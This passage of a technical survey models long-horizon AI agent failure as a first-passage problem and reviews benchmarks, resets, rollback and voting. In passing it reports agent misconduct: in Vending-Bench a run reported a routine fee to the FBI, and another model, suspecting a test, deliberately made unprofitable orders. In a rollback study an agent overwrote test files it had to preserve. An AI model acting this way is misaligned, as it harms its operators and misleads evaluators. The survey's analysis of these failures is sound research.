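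Changing the length of the run would be a better test. Under compounding with $q = 5$, doubling the number of steps lowers the critical size from 14 to about 12. Under a threshold without noise, the critical size stays the same once runs are long enough for the collapse to happen. Song and Cai found a statistically significant effect of run length but do not report its size. Compounding predicts such an effect, but so does a noisy threshold, because longer runs have more time to escape.

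Song and Cai use "phase transition" only for a sharp change on their grid and do not claim that the change would become infinitely sharp in a larger system. In that sense, their result is sound. Success went from 100% to zero under the same 40-step limit, so the risk per step must depend on load. Load per step is the better predictor here, but the data do not show whether there is a threshold or a steeply rising error rate.

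### HORIZON

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) reports similar drops across more varied work. Its benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by adding necessary steps to a short one or by joining several short ones. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced over 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In each domain, success fell sharply beyond a certain number of subtasks. The fall came after very few subtasks on websites and after more on operating systems and databases, so the number of subtasks alone is a poor predictor of failure across domains.

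The paper gives exact success rates for the robot arms at four levels of length. The table compares them with the rates that would result if success fell by a constant factor from each level to the next, chosen to match the first and last values.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, observed | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Constant factor of 0.43 | 93% | 40% | 17% | 7% |
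| Claude Sonnet 4, observed | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| Constant factor of 0.34 | 96% | 33% | 11% | 4% |

All the observed rates are multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from nine tasks attempted three times, and the gaps in the middle columns could be due to chance. The apparent sudden collapse is therefore compatible with a constant risk per added level.

However, that risk is much higher than the short tasks suggest. If a second subtask were only as risky as the first, GPT-5 mini's success rate at level 2 would be about $0.926^2$, or 86%, rather than 41%. The gap may arise because the agent writes its whole plan before the robot arms move and cannot correct it afterward, so it must plan more at once for a longer task. This suggests that how much the agent must plan at once matters more than the number of steps, and a model with self-correction does not apply.

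The selection of tasks may exaggerate the first drop in two other domains, websites and operating systems. There, HORIZON started from tasks that GPT-5 mini had solved in every baseline run. Some of those successes were probably luck, so the model's success rate would likely fall on a second attempt even on the same tasks. HORIZON also changes the number of steps and the number of goals together, so its results don't separate their effects.

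### Slow decay and false meltdowns

Reliability in *Beyond pass@1* declines less abruptly than the paper describes. The paper says that reliability decays faster than constant risk allows, which is true of its two examples. But if long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones, as the paper assumes for Qwen3 30B, eight of the ten models did better on the long tasks than constant risk predicts. The average predicted success rate is 46%, and the observed average was 50.5%. The decay is even slower when task length is measured in human time. A constant risk that gives 76% success on a five-minute task would leave almost no successes at two hours, yet the models completed 52% of tasks that take people at least that long.

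The kind of work made a large difference. On software tasks, the average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people as long. The number of agent steps is therefore a better predictor than human time.

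The number of steps explains only part of the collapse. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its short runs and 25% of its very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 2% and 11%. The paper attributes this to errors that persist from step to step, but an agent that fails at the first subtask has not yet reached the later ones. Longer tasks seem to be harder from the start, as they were in Zhao's experiments, although the first subtask of a long task may also be bigger.

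The paper also tries to date sudden collapse with a "meltdown onset point", which is itself a first passage time. Software looks at the last five tool calls, calculates the share $p_i$ that went to each tool, and computes the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

which is zero if all five calls use one tool and 2.32 bits if they use five different ones. A meltdown begins when $H$ first exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

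With five calls, $H$ can take only a few values. Two tools used twice each and one used once give 1.52 bits, while one tool used twice and three used once each give 1.92. The threshold lies between these two values, so the measure registers a meltdown whenever five calls in a row involve at least four different tools and the previous five were less varied. An agent that lists the files, reads one, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again meets the first condition while working normally. An agent stuck repeating one call has an entropy of zero, so the measure never registers a meltdown, even though the paper's definition of meltdown includes looping.

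DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown rate of 19% on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 had 13%, while most weaker models had none. These two models also completed the largest shares of subtasks. The paper calls this a paradox and suggests that strong models try more ambitious strategies, but they may just use a wider range of tools. The rates are not evidence for jumps or thresholds.

### Runs that derail in Vending-Bench

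*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives clearer examples of sudden failure. An agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email and paying a fee of 2 dollars a day. A run can last up to 2,000 messages. Every model derailed in some of its five runs.

A misread delivery date usually triggered the collapse. On the morning a delivery was due, an agent assumed its goods had arrived, tried to stock the machine and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but one Claude 3.5 Sonnet run declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. One o3-mini run began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

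These runs fit a jump into a second valley like the one in Kramers' model. They do not fit slow diffusion, because one wrong belief about a delivery can end a run. The mistake takes the agent out of normal operation, and its own messages then keep it from returning. Recovery was rare but possible. A Gemini 2.0 Flash run gave up by message 245, worked out more than 800 messages later that its goods had arrived, and went on to make some sales.

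A full memory does not seem to trigger the collapse. The agents saw only their last 30,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after that window had filled. Across the averages for nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167. With only nine data points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the correlation is weak evidence.

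Since each decision is simple, the number of chances to make the fatal mistake should predict failure better than load does, so it would be natural to measure time in deliveries rather than messages or tokens. The hazard per delivery may not be constant, because four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days and the fifth did well. Getting through the first delivery may make later ones safer.

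The current version of the benchmark is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes runs that last a simulated year and include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Current agents nevertheless seem to derail much less. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes the benchmark's developer, Andon Labs, as saying that the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of 15,515 dollars over five runs, plus or minus 1,074. This margin suggests that none of the five runs collapsed early and ended with nothing, because one such run would have raised it to at least 3,900 dollars, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

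Five runs without an early collapse are weak evidence about rare failures. A model that derailed in 45% of its runs would have a 5% chance of getting through five in a row. The final balance also does not show when a late failure happened, and a run can earn low profits without collapsing. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 9,235 dollars over six runs, less than its predecessor Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected throughout the year that it was being tested, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. A first passage model has no failure time for such a run unless the modeler sets a boundary on profit.

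## Restarts, checks and votes that delay failure

A vending agent that wrongly closed its business might recover if the harness restored its state from the morning before the delivery. A harness can also reset an agent before anything goes wrong, or generate the same step several times and take a vote. These interventions work well under some models of failure and do nothing under others, so measuring their effects can help test those models.

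### Resets before a failure

Suppose the harness resets the agent every $d$ steps. It keeps the finished work, which someone has verified, and returns everything else to its starting condition, for example by clearing the model's input. If $S$ is the survival function without resets, the probability of surviving $n$ steps becomes

$$S(d)^{n/d}.$$

The table gives survival to step 100. Both random walks have a drift of 0.1 toward the boundary and $\sigma = 1$.

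| Model | No resets | Reset every 25 steps | Reset every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk starting 10 units from the boundary | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Constant risk of 1.1% per step | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Random walk starting 2 units from the boundary | 4% | 0.1% | 0.005% |

In the first row, each reset undoes the movement toward the boundary. Under constant risk, a fresh agent is as likely to fail as an old one, so resets change nothing. In the last row, resets make failure more likely because the surviving runs have moved away from the boundary and a reset puts them back near it. This would happen to an agent that gradually works out an unclear brief if the reset erased what it had learned.

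If a run has a Weibull hazard with shape $k$, splitting it into $r$ equal stretches with a reset between them multiplies the cumulative hazard by $r^{1-k}$. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* estimated a median $k$ of about 1.9 for leading models on METR's newer suite. If that is right, three evenly spaced resets, which give $r = 4$, would raise a 50% success rate to 82%. The rate would stay at 50% with a constant hazard and fall to 30% with $k = 0.6$. A few dozen tasks per group could detect differences this large, provided the agent loses nothing it needs at each reset.

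There is some evidence that resets help. When Qwen3-8B restarted from a correct value halfway through a task, its failure rate returned to that of a short task. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents ran for tens of hours, but after a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops. Summarising the conversation when it grew too long did not prevent this, but resetting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files.

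### Why hard tasks stay hard

A reset gives the agent a new start on the same task. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, overall success was 48% at 100 minutes and 28% at 300. Resets every 100 minutes would leave success at 300 minutes unchanged, because the hazard within each task is constant. Applying the reset formula to the pooled curve would wrongly predict a drop to $0.48^3$, or 11%. The formula treats the tasks after each reset as a fresh mixture, but those still going at 100 minutes are mostly easy.

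Resets can therefore be used to distinguish two explanations of a falling hazard. If each agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, resets that erase this gain lower the success rate. If the hazard falls only because the hard tasks fail first, resets don't change the success rate.

### Stochastic resetting

The physicists Evans and Majumdar studied random resets in *Diffusion with Stochastic Resetting* (2011). A particle diffuses without drift until it finds a target, and at random moments, at an average rate $r$, it jumps back to its starting point. With the target at distance $a$, the mean first passage time is

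$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{e^{a\sqrt{2r}/\sigma}-1}{r}.$$

Without resets, the mean time to reach the target is infinite. Very frequent resets also make it very long, because they cut off the paths that lead to the target (*Diffusion with Optimal Resetting*, 2011). The mean time is shortest at $r^* \approx 1.27\,\sigma^2/a^2$.

In the agent model, the target is failure, so the reset rate that is optimal for a search gives an agent the shortest mean time to failure. With $a = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, this rate is one reset every 79 steps, and the mean time to failure is 309 steps. Resetting every 10 steps raises the mean to 865 steps, and resetting every 5 steps raises it to about 2,800. Resetting less often than every 79 steps also raises the mean, but only because a few runs last very long. With no resets, half of the runs still fail within 220 steps.

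Resets at fixed intervals delay failure longer than resets at random times. Resetting at every tenth step gives a mean time to failure of about 6,400 steps, compared with 865 when resets come every 10 steps on average, because random timing sometimes leaves long gaps. In *Diffusion under time-dependent resetting*, Pal, Kundu and Evans (2015) let the reset rate depend on the time since the last reset and found that a threshold rule is at least locally optimal for reaching a target quickly.

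For any process, the effect of rare random resets depends on the mean and variance of the failure times:

$$\left.\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]}{dr}\right|_{r=0} = \tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}[\tau]^2-\text{Var}(\tau)\right).$$

Resets delay failure if the standard deviation of the failure times is smaller than their mean, and hasten it if the standard deviation is larger. If the risk of failure is constant, the two are equal and resets have no effect. The failure times must come from repeated runs of one task, because pooling easy and hard tasks raises the standard deviation.

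### Checking the work and rolling back

If the risk of failure is constant, resetting the agent before it fails doesn't help. A check can still help by catching a failure and sending the agent back, so that the failure is no longer absorbing and only adds extra work.

Suppose the harness checks the work every $d$ steps, at a price of $c$ steps per check, and repeats the whole segment if it finds an error. An attempt succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^d$, so the expected cost of an $n$-step task is

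$$\frac{n}{d}\,(d+c)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-d}.$$

Checking more often adds overhead but wastes less work when a check finds an error. When $c\varepsilon$ is small, the interval between checks that minimizes overhead and wasted work together is about $\sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with large numbers. The model's error rate was 4.9% per step. Constant risk at that rate would give 45% success, and 51 of 100 unchecked chains succeeded. Each check took as much work as 0.874 steps, so the best interval between checks was about four steps. With checks at that interval, only 1 of another 100 chains failed, and the average chain took the work of 25.2 steps instead of 16, or 58% more. That total excludes the work done by software that first collapsed each block of four calculations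 into one for the checker, a shortcut that few real tasks offer.

The same paper tested chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 67 of 70 chains when each prompt repeated the full history. It solved all 70 when each prompt contained only the results it needed and the model also checked its answers. The difference in chains solved could be due to chance, but input fell from 35,124 tokens per chain to 3,217.

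Most checks miss some errors. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a check passes every correct step and a fifth of the wrong ones. About 1% of accepted steps ($0.01/0.96$) are then wrong. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that allowing more retries does not change this share as long as the check stays the same. The check raises the probability of completing 100 steps without an error from 0.6% to 35%, but this probability still falls exponentially with the number of steps.

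### Rewinding working agents

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rollback on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Their harness saves the model's input and the working files at every decision. An agent that considers itself stuck chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness then restores that checkpoint and adds the note. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has not met. A run ends in failure if five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement.

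GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Model's input not restored | 65.9% |
| No note | 51.2% |

Rewinding without the note did worse than not rewinding. This makes sense if some steps are hard for the model, because an agent with no memory of its mistake is likely to repeat it. Rewinding without restoring the files did even worse, because the agent's history no longer matched the files. Each figure probably comes from a single run per assignment, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps.

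Agents that were already stuck rarely recovered by continuing. Starting from 50 stuck points, agents that continued recovered in 4 cases, while agents that could rewind recovered in 15. A stuck state is therefore close to absorbing unless the harness can undo it.

A full restart can be worse than carrying on, because it throws away correct work that the agent then has to get through again. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks, agents succeeded 78.7% of the time when they continued, 70.8% when they restarted from the beginning with lessons from earlier attempts, and 83.1% when they could rewind to an earlier point. In one assignment, an agent repaired a software library but then overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. Restarting recovered the files but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 restarts met all the requirements. Rewinding to just before the overwrite kept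 both the files and the repairs, and the agent finished the assignment.

Zhuang and colleagues found that rewinding helped more on tasks where agents without it had produced longer runs. This could mean that risk rises during a run, but a run can also be long because the agent was stuck. The tests had no limit on tokens or steps, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) reports that a similar method, run with limited budgets, raised average success by at most 6.57 percentage points.

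Recovery's effect on token use varies widely. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on one benchmark and 3.6 times as many output tokens on another. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it used 24% fewer tokens and succeeded more often. Rewinding cannot undo anything outside the saved files, such as an email the agent has sent.

Agents are less reliable when they have to reconstruct an earlier state themselves. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models long data analyses averaging 33 requests each. The models did best when setting up an analysis and worst when asked to return to an earlier version of it. Some of that difference may come from when the requests were made, because accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task.

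### Voting as a first passage problem

Voting needs no separate checker. The harness repeatedly samples the same step from the model until one answer leads by $m$ votes. If there are only two possible answers and the correct one gets each vote with probability $p$, its lead is again a gambler's ruin random walk, which starts at 0 and stops at $+m$ or $-m$.

Every sequence of votes that ends at $+m$ has $m$ more correct votes than wrong ones. Swapping correct and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends at $-m$ and is $((1-p)/p)^m$ times as likely. The chance of choosing the wrong answer is therefore

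$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, a lead of three gives an error rate of about one in a million per step, so a million-step task has a 36% chance of finishing without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%, while the average number of votes per step rises only from 3.1 to 4.1. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes for a task of $n$ steps is proportional to $n\ln n$.

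### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this rule in a system called MAKER. Its task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, MAKER completed all of them without an error.

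Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. With a required lead of three votes, the puzzle took at least 3.1 million votes. Giving each call more moves would make voting far more expensive, because entire answers have to match. With a 1% error rate per move and a 95% target for the whole task, using 1,000-move calls would cost about 17,000 times as much as using one-move calls.

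The voting formula assumes independent errors. In a test on 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1 mini never made an error on the same step in two separate runs. But in the full puzzle, when the researchers kept long or badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than independence predicts. The error rate rose from about 0.1% to about 10% in responses longer than roughly 700 tokens. MAKER therefore discarded any response over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which removed some of the shared errors. One step still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that step, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

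The main objection is that the researchers supplied the plan. Every prompt included a rule that determined the next move, so the experiment tested only execution. Cognizant's own account, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), also describes the task as executing "a known plan". In a smaller experiment, agents also voted on how to break up a multiplication problem. They multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers about 95% of the time.

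### Steps that most votes get wrong

Voting fails if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the wrong one 77% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten raises this to 98%. Since more votes reduce random errors but make systematic ones more likely, the effect of voting on a step shows which kind of error the step produces.

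Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. They again gave the models the strategy. Most moves had almost no errors, but on the larger puzzles GPT-5.2 and o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Their method, LEAD, first takes several votes on a move. If the votes disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and the one before it, and LEAD takes another vote on the move where the predictions overlap. Looking ahead can expose a mistake that is not visible in a single move. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates.

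| Pieces in each row | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on single moves | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The success of single-move voting rises and falls as the puzzle gets longer, so length cannot be the main cause of failure. A few hard moves explain the pattern better. LEAD does not catch every systematic error, because it accepts a move when all the first votes agree. If the model makes the same mistake on a move 90% of the time, 13 votes would all agree on the wrong move about a quarter of the time, and LEAD would miss the error.

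Voting is harder on open-ended work because correct answers can take different forms. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples added only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 on a test of function calls.

Using different models for the votes helps only if their errors differ. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated between open-weight models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlations are in the measured range, even an unlimited number of voters would reduce the error rate only from 20% to between 4% and 18%.
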